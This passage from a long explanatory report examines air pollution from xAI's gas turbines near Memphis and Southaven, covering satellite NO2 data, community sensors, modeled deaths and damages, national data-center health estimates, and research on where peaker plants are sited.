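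The satellite data therefore can't show whether the turbines have broken the one-hour standard anywhere. That would take ground monitors or a computer model of the plume like those in major-source permit applications. Satellite maps also blur the edges of the hotspot, because each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4 km, and they don't measure fine particles.

### The evidence from Colossus 1 in 2025

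The first satellite evidence about xAI's turbines covered its original site in Memphis. At the request of TIME magazine, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared NO2 in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average had risen by 3% and peak levels immediately around the data center by 79%. Campaigners have quoted the 79% figure far more often.

The 3% figure is more dependable than the peak, which depends on a few readings and can change a lot with one still day. The researchers identified the Allen gas plant, about 1.7 km from Colossus 1, as another possible source. Qiang and colleagues applied their own method to Colossus 1 for the autumn of 2024, when xAI had only part of its Memphis fleet, and found an increase of 0.25 with an interval that starts at zero. They did not attribute the increase to the turbines, because Allen's emissions could have changed as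 well.

Environmental health researchers at the University of Memphis concluded that air pollution had worsened only slightly after the data center opened. The nearest neighborhoods had no permanent monitors, so the researchers had to combine measurements with calculations, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. Their result fits the small average change in the satellite data.

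The City of Memphis ran its own air test on June 13 and 16, 2025, while the unpermitted turbines were still there. Its contractors set out samplers for 10 to 13 hours at City Hall, a church near Boxtown and a golf course in Whitehaven. The city announced that the contractors had found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants and called the results "definitive and reassuring". The Memphis Flyer reported that xAI welcomed the results as independent evidence.

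Krystal Pollitt, who studies air pollution at the Yale School of Public Health, praised the range of pollutants tested but said the wind was blowing the wrong way. It came from the south or south-southwest when sampling began each day, which would have carried the exhaust away from the church, according to MLK50 (2025). The contractors had also put the church's sampler under a staircase, where the building could block the air, and two days is too short to capture varied weather. City Hall is downtown, more than 10 km from the turbines. John Walke of the NRDC agreed about the wind, and the city declined to comment on it.

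The laboratory found no NO2 at any site, but its method could not detect a 10-to-13-hour average below about 20 parts per billion. For particles, the detection limit was 31 to 42 micrograms per cubic metre, so the air could have held three times the federal annual limit of 9 without the test detecting any. The test could rule out an acute danger at three spots on two days, but it could not have detected a moderate increase, even with the wind in the right direction.

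The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the city had not measured ozone. The objection is fair for Memphis air in general but weaker for a test of the turbines, because their exhaust adds ozone mainly far downwind and a reading in Boxtown would have shown little about xAI's contribution. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines that summer, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

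### Sensors on porches

Residents then began measuring the air themselves. Memphis Community Against Pollution committed $250,000 and worked with CEEJH, a research group that supports community monitoring. They put PurpleAir sensors, which estimate PM2.5 by shining a laser through the air, in Boxtown, Southaven, and the Westwood and Whitehaven area. From November 11, 2025 to March 11, 2026, PM2.5 exceeded 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 62% of hours. The average in Westwood and Whitehaven was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre (Stephenson, 2026, *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed to unsafe air pollution*).

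The Shelby County Health Department objected that the sensors are not approved for regulatory use, tend to read high in cold, humid weather, and had run beside official monitors only at the start. It also objected to comparing four months of readings with an annual limit. Vivek Ravichandran, who directs research at CEEJH, replied that his team had used the EPA's correction formula and that the nearest county station is 15 to 20 miles from some of these neighborhoods, the Memphis Flyer reported.

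The share of hours above 9 sounds worse than it is, because a place that just met the annual limit would still exceed 9 in many hours. Shelby County Health Department's *2026 Ambient Air Monitoring Network Plan* (2026) gives the official three-year average for the Memphis area as 8.6. An average above 15 is more worrying, and the sensors' known errors would have to be large to explain it.

Neither figure can be attributed to the turbines yet. The sensors recorded no change from before the fleet, the Southaven fleet was still fairly small that winter, and PM2.5 comes from many sources. CEEJH plans a follow-up using wind data to trace where the particles come from.

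The readings closest to the turbines come from Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant and installed three monitors at home. Over four months they recorded PM2.5 above the EPA's daily limit about a third of the time, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, but they also could not show how much of it came from the plant. Such frequent high readings would be extraordinary for an American suburb, and none of the official monitors in the Memphis area recorded a violation in the first five months of 2026. Dust from building the permanent plant or instrument errors could account for part of the difference. An approved monitor on her street would show whether PM2.5 levels there are as high as her readings.

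### Why the hotspot has no official NO2 monitor

The two nearest NO2 monitors that regulators have recently operated are in Tennessee, 25 km from the turbines, and in Arkansas, 28 km away. Qiang and colleagues found no detectable increase in the NO2 columns that satellites measured above either one in spring, so even perfect records from the monitors would have missed the plume. The Tennessee monitor had supplied no 2026 data to the EPA by May. The only Mississippi monitor that had supplied any is on the Gulf Coast, about 530 km from the turbines.

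This gap breaks no rule. The EPA sets the minimum number of NO2 monitors by a metropolitan area's population and traffic, and agencies place them to measure typical air or air beside busy roads. The Memphis area, with about 1.35 million people in three states, needs two. Tennessee, Arkansas and Mississippi have agreed to share the requirement, and the county's plan lists two monitors in operation. None of the states has to add a monitor when a large new source appears. A major-source permit can require an operator to measure the surrounding air, but the temporary turbines have no permit.

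Regulators rely mainly on monitors to judge whether an area meets the national standards. Without a monitor in the hotspot, NO2 there could exceed the standard without an official finding.

A new air-monitoring station is coming to southwest Memphis, where the county had operated none for more than a decade. The EPA approved and funded it, according to Hardiman's *Air-monitoring station headed to South Memphis*, and the county planned to open it in June 2026. The county's 2026 plan mentions carbon monoxide and ozone monitors for the site, called Riverview, but no NO2 monitor. Those monitors will help track the city's smog, but they are poorly suited to following a turbine plume, whose clearest marker near the source is NO2.

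Satellites can fill part of the gap by detecting a large fleet without SCR, but they cannot check whether a well-controlled plant is keeping to its permit. Qiang and colleagues estimate that their method would detect about 100 kg of NOx an hour at this site, if the inventory is right. Gauld and colleagues could not have detected the 47 kg an hour that the permanent plant's permit allows. Satellites will also provide another test of the Southaven finding. Most of the turbines without SCR must stop between March and July 2027, and if those turbines caused the rise in NO2, the level around the site should then fall well below that of 2026.

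## Estimates of illness and death, near the turbines and far away

Satellites showed where NO2 rose around the Southaven turbines, but not whether anyone became ill. Researchers calculate how many deaths a plant's emissions probably cause, because a heart attack brought on by fine particles looks like any other on a death certificate. The main estimate for the Southaven fleet is about four deaths a year, more than four-fifths of them outside Mississippi.

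### From exhaust to deaths and dollars

Nearly all the estimates go through the same steps:

1. Estimate how many tons of each pollutant the plant emits in a year.
2. Use an air-quality model to work out how much those tons raise PM2.5 in each place downwind.
3. Apply a dose-response relationship, which links long-term exposure to PM2.5 with the risk of dying, and add up the extra deaths.
4. Multiply the deaths by a standard dollar value.

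The most detailed air-quality models simulate weather and chemistry hour by hour, which takes a lot of computing. Most researchers who study a single plant instead use a reduced-complexity model such as InMAP or AP4. The version of InMAP that Qiang and colleagues used for Southaven is a table, calculated in advance, of how much each ton emitted at a given spot and height raises annual average PM2.5 in every part of the country. Doubling the emissions doubles the estimated rise everywhere.

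The formula for deaths is:

deaths per year = population × baseline death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM2.5))

Here ΔPM2.5 is the rise in PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), and β is how steeply the risk of dying increases with exposure. The usual source for β is a 2009 analysis of volunteers whom the American Cancer Society followed for many years. It found that the risk of dying rises by about 6% for each additional 10 µg/m³, so β is ln(1.06) ÷ 10, or about 0.00583.

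Suppose one million people live downwind of a plant that raises PM2.5 by 0.02 µg/m³, and 0.8% of them die each year from all causes:

- deaths expected anyway: 1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000;
- share added by the pollution: 1 − e^(−0.00583 × 0.02) ≈ 0.000117;
- extra deaths: 8,000 × 0.000117 ≈ 0.9 a year.

If the baseline death rate were 1.6%, the same pollution would cause about 1.9 deaths a year. The formula multiplies the existing risk, so the same pollution does more harm where people are older or sicker. But Qiang and colleagues used one death rate for each county, so if people in southwest Memphis die at a higher rate than people in the rest of Shelby County, the model understates the deaths there.

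A 0.02 µg/m³ rise in PM2.5 is too small for anyone to notice, but it may still do harm because it adds to pollution people already breathe. The average PM2.5 concentration in the Memphis area is about 8.6 µg/m³, and the plant in the example would raise it to 8.62. A threshold below which particles are harmless would matter only if it were above the existing level. The EPA has treated PM2.5 as having no threshold, and studies have found higher death rates even where the air meets the federal limit. It remains uncertain how steeply death rates rise with PM2.5 at these levels.

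In the last step, Qiang and colleagues valued each death at $11.3 million in 2019 dollars, an EPA figure. Economists derive such values from surveys and from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $113 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.3 million to prevent one death. Analysts normally use the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income, so a death in a poor neighborhood counts as much as one in a rich neighborhood.

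### The estimates for the Southaven turbines

Qiang and colleagues applied this method to the temporary fleet's estimated 216 kg of NOx an hour, counting only particulate nitrate. In their main calculation, they used two years of hourly weather data to calculate how high the hot exhaust rises before it spreads. This gave 4.4 deaths and $49 million in damages a year, or about $26,000 per metric ton of NOx.

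| Model and assumption | Deaths per year | Damages per year |
|---|---|---|
| InMAP, hourly plume heights (main estimate) | 4.4 | $49 million |
| InMAP, exhaust released at ground level | 5.4 | $61 million |
| AP4, exhaust released at ground level | 6.0 | $68 million |
| EASIUR, a third simplified model | 1.5 | $17 million |
| InMAP, newer dose-response study of US adults | 8.5 | About $96 million |
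| InMAP, dose-response study of people over 65 | 3.4 | About $38 million |

The choice of dose-response study affects the estimate more than the choice between InMAP and AP4. A large 2019 study of US adults found that risk rises by 12% per 10 µg/m³, compared with 6% in the older study of Cancer Society volunteers, who were less representative of the population. Using the 12% figure almost doubles the estimated deaths. Qiang and colleagues kept the 6% figure mainly so that others could compare their results with earlier work using the same model. Their main estimate is therefore cautious, though the study of Medicare records for people over 65 suggests an increase of about 6.6%, which is close to the figure they used.

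The emissions are also uncertain. If the turbines ran at 60 to 100% load when they were on, the main estimate would range from 3.3 to 5.4 deaths. If they emitted 870 kg an hour all year, InMAP would give nearly 18 deaths. Gauld and colleagues derived that rate from satellite data, but it has less support than the inventory's.

The estimates also differ on where people die. InMAP's main calculation assigns 82% of the deaths to states other than Mississippi, which authorized the turbines. That share is 76% if the pollution is assumed to be released at ground level, and about 97% in AP4. InMAP is probably the better guide to harm near the plant, because its cells are about 1 km wide in cities, while AP4 predicts one concentration for a whole county.

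The alternative to on-site turbines is usually grid power, whose pollution also kills people. Counting NOx alone, Qiang and colleagues found that the fleet causes $9.95 of health damage per megawatt-hour delivered, against $2.75 for the region's grid. When they added sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the two were about equal. Coal plants cause 99% of the grid's sulfur dioxide damage and 76% of its damage from direct particles. The fleet's damage was 61 to 68% of the grid's in the AP4 model, and 131 to 144% in the InMAP model with ground-level release.

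The turbines may not have caused more deaths nationally than grid power would have, but they changed who bears the harm. Much of the harm from grid power would have fallen on people near and downwind of coal plants elsewhere in the region. The turbines put a new source of pollution beside homes in Southaven and southern Memphis.

### Michael Cork's estimate for the permanent plant

Another study, by the biostatistician Michael Cork, estimated that the 41 permanent turbines xAI is building in Southaven would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damages a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The law center commissioned the study and represents the NAACP against xAI. It released the results on February 16, 2026, three days after giving notice of the lawsuit and the day before the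 state's permit hearing.

The study found the largest increases in PM2.5 in Whitehaven, Westwood, Horn Lake and Southaven, up to 0.5 µg/m³ in some communities. The law center compared the added risk of death at that level to the average American's risk of dying in a drunk-driving crash. With a baseline death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives 23 extra deaths a year per million people at the 6% slope and 45 at the 12% slope. The comparison is reasonable, since drunk-driving crashes kill roughly 37 Americans per million each year, which is within that range.

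The two Southaven estimates can't be compared directly because they count different things. The damage estimate for the permanent plant is almost as high as the one for the temporary fleet, though the plant would be allowed only about a fifth as much NOx. Cork included illnesses as well as deaths, and also the particles that the turbines emit directly, nearly 20 tons a year under the proposed permit. At Qiang and colleagues' rate of $26,000 per metric ton, the NOx that the permit allows the permanent turbines would cause only about $9.5 million in damages.

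Ammonia slip from SCR could account for part of the difference. Qiang and colleagues calculated that if 29 of the temporary turbines had SCR, each 1 ppm of ammonia in their exhaust would do $1.64 million of damage a year. The permanent plant could generate several times as much electricity as those 29 turbines, and its permit allows the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.8 ppm. If it emitted ammonia at those limits all year, the ammonia alone might do $10 million or more of damage.

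Cork has made similar estimates elsewhere, mostly for groups and local officials involved in permit disputes, through a consulting firm he founded with his former adviser, Francesca Dominici. For a conservation group in Virginia, they studied a Vantage data center in Loudoun County that runs on gas turbines (Cork and Dominici, 2026, *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*). They estimated 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53 million to $99 million in damages a year, according to the Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*. Cork attributes the high figure partly to the dense population around Washington, D.C.

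Those Virginia figures come to about $15 million per death, including the cost of illnesses. At the same ratio, the $30 to 44 million for the permanent Southaven plant would mean two or three deaths a year.

The clients' interest is a reason to check the work, but the method is standard and the total is of the same order as independent estimates for the site. The peak of 0.5 µg/m³ is less certain because it depends heavily on how high the plume rises in the model. The plant may also emit less than its permit allows. Cork himself says it can be surprisingly hard to know how much a plant emits, because data on running hours are often missing.

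### National estimates for data centers on the grid

Three recent studies estimate the harm from all US data centers. They cover grid electricity, and one adds diesel backup generators, but none includes the on-site gas plants that this kind of development relies on. They are still useful for judging the harm from using grid power instead and for seeing how far power plant pollution spreads.

| Study | Year modeled | Result | Which power plants count |
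|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 433 deaths, $6.7 billion | A share of every plant in the region |
| Han and colleagues, low growth | 2028 | 705 deaths, $11.7 billion | Same |
| Han and colleagues, high growth | 2028 | 1,262 deaths, $20.9 billion | Same |
| Muller | 2025 | $4.6 billion from air pollution | A share of every plant in the region |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | About 650 deaths | Plants that run more because of data centers |

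The estimate that campaigners and journalists are most likely to quote, more than $20 billion a year in health costs, comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The estimate was made with COBRA, the EPA's screening model, and applies only to 2028 and only if data centers' electricity use more than triples from its 2023 level. It assumes that data centers share responsibility for every power plant in their region in proportion to the electricity they use, and that diesel backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. This high-growth case includes about 600,000 episodes of asthma symptoms.

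In 2023, data centers accounted for only 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in US power plants, factories and buildings. The average household's share was $47, but in the worst-affected county it was more than $300. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help to power data centers in neighboring Virginia.

Han and colleagues caution that COBRA's baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018. Many coal plants have closed since then and some rules have changed, so the forecast for 2028 could be much too high or much too low.

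Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that about 2,800 data centers caused $24.6 billion in total damages in 2025. Of that, $20 billion is climate damage from greenhouse gases, at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, so the total does not confirm Han's figure. Air pollution accounts for the other $4.6 billion, which implies a few hundred deaths a year.

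That is about $18 of air-pollution damage per megawatt-hour, roughly half of Han's $38 for 2023. Muller used power plants' actual 2025 emissions, counted only deaths and applied the 6% slope. Han and colleagues used older emission projections, included illnesses and took the midpoint between slopes of about 6.6% and 12%. When Muller substituted a steeper dose-response relationship, the total rose by $6.1 billion, which would more than double the air-pollution portion.

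Muller also estimates that data centers in Virginia cause nearly 18% of the national damages but contribute less than 3% of the industry's economic output, while those in California cause 2% of the damages and contribute 37% of the output. Nationally, the damages come to about 5% of output, and Muller argues that the AI-related share is small compared with the likely productivity gains. Even if that is right, the gains go largely to people other than those who breathe the pollution.

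The third study, *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines which power plants run more because of data centers. The MIT-led team simulated the hourly output of more than 10,000 generators and the power lines between regions, then ran the extra emissions through a detailed atmospheric model of how pollutants form and travel. *Environmental Research Letters* published the study on November 19, 2026.

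MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* reports an estimate that data centers caused about 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone. This was 5.3% of all deaths from US electricity generation. Data centers' electricity demand was concentrated in northern Virginia and Texas, but death rates were highest in Iowa, Nevada, South Dakota and Kansas. Virginia and Texas had about half the rate of most Midwestern states. When demand rises in Virginia, the extra power probably comes from the Ohio Valley, which has more old plants.

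Chen and colleagues' total is 50% higher than Han's for the same year. One likely reason is that Chen's team counts pollution from the plants that respond to extra demand, which burn gas or coal, while Han uses an average share of the grid, which also includes nuclear, wind and hydroelectric power. Chen's approach is better for estimating how many deaths would not have happened without data centers. Han's and Muller's approach is suited to dividing responsibility fairly among everyone who uses the grid. Over a decade, large data centers also lead companies to build new plants and keep old ones open, which a simulation of 2023 can't include.

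### Why neighbors face the highest risk although most deaths fall elsewhere

Residents of Southaven and Memphis say that they bear the pollution, and the models place most of the deaths somewhere else. Both are right. A person near the turbines breathes much more of the added pollution than a person 500 km away, but there are far more people far away. Dividing the deaths in Qiang and colleagues' main estimate by the 2020 population shows the difference:

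| Place | Residents | Share of deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 3.0 million | 18% | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Tennessee | 6.9 million | 35% | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Rest of the contiguous US | 319 million | 47% | 2.0 | 0.006 |

The rest of the country has more deaths than Mississippi and almost as many as Mississippi and Tennessee combined, but the average person there faces about a fortieth of the average Mississippian's risk. Tennessee has nearly twice as many deaths as Mississippi because more than twice as many people live there. Tennessee's average also hides local differences, since someone in Whitehaven breathes far more of the exhaust than someone in Nashville.

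Sixteen states each have more than 1% of the estimated Southaven deaths, and about a quarter of the deaths occur more than 500 km away. Counting the particles that the turbines emit directly would put a larger share of the deaths nearby. If 50,000 people near the permanent plant breathed an extra 0.5 µg/m³, Cork's peak figure, the formula would give 1.2 deaths a year among them.

The place closest to a source of pollution isn't always the worst off. Han and colleagues estimated that backup diesel generators at Virginia's data centers cause 13 to 19 deaths a year across the country if they emit a tenth of what they are allowed. Loudoun County has the largest concentration of data centers but ranks tenth in cost per household, at about $30 a year. The cost is about $100 in Fairfax City and between $41 and $47 in three Maryland counties.

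A government that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible would count all the harm from each ton of pollution, near the plant or far away. One that wants to protect the people at greatest risk would look first at the neighborhoods next to the plant. Cleaning the exhaust serves both aims, but they can conflict over where to build, because moving a plant from a poor neighborhood to a site upwind of a large city could increase total deaths.

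### What the death estimates leave out

The main Southaven estimate covers only deaths from one type of particle formed from one pollutant.

Qiang and colleagues included directly emitted particles and a little sulfur dioxide only when they compared the fleet with the grid. If including them raised the main estimate by the same proportion, it would be roughly seven deaths a year instead of 4.4.

Qiang and colleagues used an EPA estimate of the benefit of each ton of NOx removed and found that counting ozone would add about 22% to the value of cleaning up the fleet's exhaust. In the MIT study, ozone caused 21% of the deaths. Most of the harm from ozone would also fall far downwind.

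No published estimate for Southaven counts new cases of childhood asthma from NO2, although this may be the most important harm near the plant. The same formula gives a rough estimate. About 30,100 children live in the hotspot, and around 1% of American children develop asthma each year, so about 300 new cases a year would be expected there without the turbines. A 2019 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by Achakulwisut and colleagues used a 26% increase in risk for each additional 10 parts per billion of NO2. If the turbines raise ground-level NO2 by 0.3 to 0.7 parts per billion, the range the satellite data suggest, they would cause about two to five additional cases a year.

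That is a rough estimate, and it could be too high or too low because it applies an afternoon average near the turbines to the whole hotspot. Still, the number of children near the plant who develop asthma because of it could be similar to the number of people nationwide who die from its nitrate particles. A child's asthma can last a lifetime, and estimates that count only deaths leave it out.

The Southaven death estimates don't include cancers from formaldehyde, which the plaintiffs' lawyers have stressed, but including them would probably change the total very little. By the EPA's risk factor, someone who breathes 1 µg/m³ of formaldehyde for a lifetime has roughly a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting cancer from it. Lifetime exposure to 0.5 µg/m³ would therefore cause about five cancers per million people, while the same exposure to PM2.5 would cause more than a thousand deaths per million,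 by the formula above. Formaldehyde matters more to the legal case and to people who already breathe other carcinogens from nearby industry.

The simplified models predict annual averages, so they miss short peaks in pollution that could send someone with asthma to hospital. COBRA estimates hospital visits, but it calculates them from average concentrations across a county.

Most of the omissions make the estimates too low. The main exception involves the models' assumption that all PM2.5 is equally dangerous per microgram. If nitrate particles are less harmful than the average mixture that people in the long-term studies breathed, this assumption would push the estimates up.

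### Health before and after power plants closed

Modelers can check predicted concentrations against air monitors, and Muller notes that researchers have done this for AP4. Predicted deaths are much harder to check, because four extra deaths a year can't be detected among the roughly three million that occur in the United States. Researchers have instead looked for changes in illness around larger plants when they shut down or installed pollution controls.

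In a 2018 paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Joan Casey and colleagues studied 57,005 births near eight California coal and oil power plants that retired between 2001 and 2011. They compared the share of babies born preterm before and after each closure, using mothers living 10 to 20 km away to account for trends unrelated to the plant. Within 5 km, the share fell from 7.0% to 5.1%. Between 5 and 10 km, it fell by 1.5 percentage points.

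This effect is larger than expected from most research on air pollution and preterm birth, so chance or other changes in those neighborhoods may explain part of it. The comparison group makes a purely coincidental decline less likely. None of the death estimates for Southaven include preterm birth.

A second study, by Casey and colleagues (*Nature Energy*, 2020), followed asthma in Louisville, Kentucky. Between 2013 and 2016, gas replaced one coal plant there, and three others installed sulfur dioxide controls. After the changes of spring 2015, hospital admissions and emergency visits for asthma fell more in the areas that had had the most coal pollution. The difference amounted to nearly 400 fewer visits a year across the county. After another plant installed controls in 2016, patients' use of rescue inhalers, recorded by digital sensors, dropped by 17% and kept falling.

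These studies are good evidence that power plant pollution causes illness nearby and that the illness declines soon after the pollution does. But they can't confirm the estimates for gas turbines, because coal plants emit large amounts of sulfur dioxide while gas plants emit almost none, and the Louisville plants polluted much more than the Southaven fleet. Part of Louisville's improvement came from switching from coal to gas.

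A third study tests the assumption that all particles are equally harmful. Lucas Henneman and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, used Medicare records to link deaths with exposure to particles from individual coal plants between 1999 and 2020. They attributed 460,000 deaths to these particles and found that the particles carried about 2.1 times the risk of PM2.5 from all sources. Particles from gas turbines could also be more or less harmful than average, and the standard formula would then be wrong for them too.

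When most of the turbines without SCR leave in 2027, researchers could attempt a study like Louisville's in Memphis and Southaven by comparing asthma visits in the hotspot with those in similar neighborhoods outside it, but the change would be hard to detect. Even if the turbines caused five new cases of childhood asthma a year, that would be less than 2% of the cases expected among the hotspot's children, and normal year-to-year variation would be several times as large.

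## Who lives near peaker plants, and what became of earlier emergency turbines

The Southaven turbines are a single fleet, so they can't show whether gas turbines usually end up near poor or Black neighborhoods. The roughly one thousand peaker plants in the United States give a larger sample. Many use simple-cycle turbines like those at Southaven, and researchers have mapped who lives around them. Older emergency turbines help show whether machines brought in for a year or two are actually removed.

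### How siting studies work

The simplest way to study siting is to draw a circle around each plant and compare the people inside it with a wider population. Reuters did this at Southaven, comparing people within five miles with those in the two surrounding counties. Researchers choose the size of the circle and the comparison population, and either choice can change the result.

A small circle around a plant covers the people who breathe the most NO2. But census areas don't line up with circles, so researchers must decide how to treat those that lie partly inside. Counting everyone in such an area includes people who live well outside the circle, while counting the area only if its center falls inside may leave out people who live right beside the plant. A large circle makes these errors matter less, but it mixes the plant's neighbors with everyone else in the city.

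Research on coal plants shows how much the radius used to define "near" matters. In *Distribution of Coal Power, Pollution, and Poverty*, Melcher, Buckingham and colleagues (2026) drew circles of four sizes around all 222 coal plants operating in the United States in 2023. They ranked neighborhoods with the Area Deprivation Index, which combines measures of income, education, employment and housing.

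| Distance from a coal plant | Residents | Black | In the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 miles | 2.8 million | 7.6% | 27.7% |
| Within 10 miles | 15.3 million | 11.2% | 22.3% |
| Within 25 miles | 60.9 million | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| Within 50 miles | 137.3 million | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| United States | 335.6 million | 12.3% | 20% |

Black Americans are underrepresented within 3 miles of a coal plant and overrepresented within 25 miles. Deprivation, by contrast, is clearly elevated close to the plants, but the excess disappears by 25 miles. Quoting a single figure could therefore mislead, even if it is accurate.

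The choice of comparison population matters as much. The Black share of residents on the Tennessee side of the Southaven hotspot is nearly twice Shelby County's but more than seven times the country's. The national comparison partly reflects Memphis being a majority-Black city. The county comparison is better for asking why the pollution falls on these neighborhoods rather than others nearby.

A distance regression avoids picking a radius. The researcher measures how far every neighborhood in the country is from its nearest plant, then estimates how that distance varies with the neighborhood's racial makeup or poverty rate, holding other characteristics constant. The result is an average over places as different as Brooklyn and rural Kansas. Like most analyses that use a radius, it also doesn't account for wind.

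### Who lives near peakers and other power plants

The broadest study of peakers is *Electricity* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programs for the US Congress. *Electricity* counted 999 peakers in 2021, defining them as plants of more than 10 MW that burn fossil fuel and generate at most 15% of what they could if they ran constantly at full power. About 70% burned mainly natural gas. Peakers had 19% of the country's generating capacity but made 3% of its electricity.

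GAO measured the distance from the center of each census tract, an area of roughly 4,000 people, to the nearest peaker. It then fitted this equation:

log(distance) = a + b × (share of residents of color) + c × (share in poverty) + controls

In the average tract, 40% of residents were people of color. A tract where the share was 71% was 9% closer to a peaker than an average tract in the same state with the same climate, population density, and distance to the nearest power plant of any kind. By the same equation, a tract is about 3% closer for each additional 10 percentage points.

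This gap is small, partly because of the controls. The control for population density removes the part of the difference that arises because peakers are concentrated in cities, where more people of color live. The control for distance to any power plant removes any disparity that peakers share with other plants. These controls make sense for testing whether race predicts location among similar places. But people near a peaker breathe its exhaust whatever the reason they live there, so the 9% probably understates how much closer people of color live to peakers overall.

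There is no standard definition of a peaker, so GAO repeated its analysis of 999 plants using three other definitions, which yielded between 665 and 1,495 plants. Communities of color were closer to peakers under all four definitions and poorer communities were closer under three, so the evidence is firmer for race than for income. GAO cautions that its model leaves out wind and stack height and can't show why the pattern exists.

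A second study, *Environmental justice and power plant emissions* (Declet-Barreto and Rosenberg, 2022), covered 310 generating units of at least 25 MW in the northeastern states that belong to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. The program caps power plants' carbon emissions and makes their owners buy permits. Declet-Barreto and Rosenberg both worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They calculated what share of each population lived within each distance of a plant. The gap between people of color and white people was widest at 6.2 miles, where it was 23.5 percentage points. The gap between people in poverty and everyone else was widest at 4.9 miles, where it was 15.3 points. The gaps shrank to less than one point beyond about 39 miles for race and 20 miles for poverty.

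These gaps look far larger than GAO's 9% partly because the curves do not adjust for differences between urban and rural areas. In the Northeast, people of color live mostly in cities, as do many of the plants' other neighbors. Declet-Barreto and Rosenberg acknowledge that they could not separate urban from rural areas in their analysis of the change from coal to gas.

The same study found that only 73 of the 310 units stood in tracts with high shares of people of color and people in poverty, and that tracts with a power plant were not significantly poorer or less white than tracts without one. These findings can be consistent with the curves. Checking only the tract where a plant stands is a crude way to identify its neighbors, because that tract may be mostly waterfront or warehouses while the people most affected live in the next one. A rural tract with a plant also counts as much in the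 average as a tract in the Bronx.

The differences were clearer among tracts with plants. About 43% of the poorer tracts with more people of color had at least two units, compared with 29% of the others. As gas replaced coal between 1995 and 2015, annual generation more than doubled in the first group and rose by 27% in the second.

The disparity is also modest when each plant is weighted by its emissions. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (Boyce, Ash and Ranalli, 2023) reports that people of color made up 38.3% of those exposed within 2.5 miles of power plants, compared with 34.2% of the population. Power plants as a group are much less concentrated near communities of color than oil refineries, for which the share was 59.5%.

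In the coal study, the least deprived neighborhoods rarely had a plant nearby, but the most deprived were not the most likely to have one. Melcher and colleagues divided neighborhoods into ten equal groups, from least to most deprived. If coal plants were spread evenly, each group would contain about 10% of the people living within 3 miles of one. The least deprived tenth contained 0.5%, the most deprived tenth 12.1%, and the eighth tenth 17.6%, the highest share. For all four distances combined, they concluded that the fourth to ninth tenths were the most exposed.

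Of the people living within 3 miles of a coal plant, 80% were white, compared with 63% nationally. Many coal plants are in rural areas, which would explain much of the difference. The 3-mile figures are approximate because Melcher and colleagues counted every neighborhood that touched the circle. They also did not account for wind or how much each plant ran.

Who lives near power plants depends on the type of plant. Peaker plants are closer to people of color, even among places with similar population density, while coal plants are near white communities that are poorer than average. Which pattern data center turbines follow depends on where developers build the data centers.

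### Whether the plants or the poverty came first

A map of today's population doesn't show whether the plant or its poorer neighbors came first. A company may have built in a poor neighborhood because land was cheap and residents had little political influence. Or better-off residents may have left after the plant was built, lowering rents and drawing in poorer families. Fairer decisions about where to build would address the first case. In the second, low rents would draw poorer people to a polluted neighborhood wherever the plant stood, so only cleaner exhaust would protect them.

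Finding out which came first requires a record of the neighborhoods from before the plants. *Historical red-lining is associated with fossil fuel power plant siting* (Cushing, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses maps that a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, made in the 1930s. The agency graded neighborhoods from A to D by lending risk, and its appraisers gave worse grades to places with Black, Asian or foreign-born residents. The maps showed D neighborhoods in red, which gave "redlining" its name.

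Cushing and colleagues matched 8,871 graded neighborhoods in 196 urban areas with 3,284 fossil fuel plants and their opening dates. They counted a neighborhood as affected if it was within 5 km of a plant and in the quarter of the surrounding circle that was usually downwind. They compared D neighborhoods with C neighborhoods because A neighborhoods were already too different in the 1930s for a fair comparison. They also controlled for region and for plants that existed before 1940.

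In every later period, D neighborhoods were more likely than C neighborhoods to get a new plant:

| Plant opened | Any fossil fuel plant | Peaker plant | Coal or oil plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1969 | 72% more likely | 133% more likely | 86% more likely |
| 1970–1999 | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| 2000–2019 | 31% | 53% | 3% |

The association was strongest for peakers in all three periods and lasted into the 2000s, more than 60 years after the maps were drawn. Among neighborhoods that had a working plant upwind in 2019, those graded D had 82% more NOx emissions upwind than those graded C.

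These results also depend on how "near" is defined. The associations were weaker when the researchers ignored wind direction. When they extended the distance to 10 km, 1940 to 1969 was the only period in which D neighborhoods were more likely to get a plant. A 10 km circle around an urban plant can cover much of a city, including neighborhoods of every grade, and so hide differences between them.

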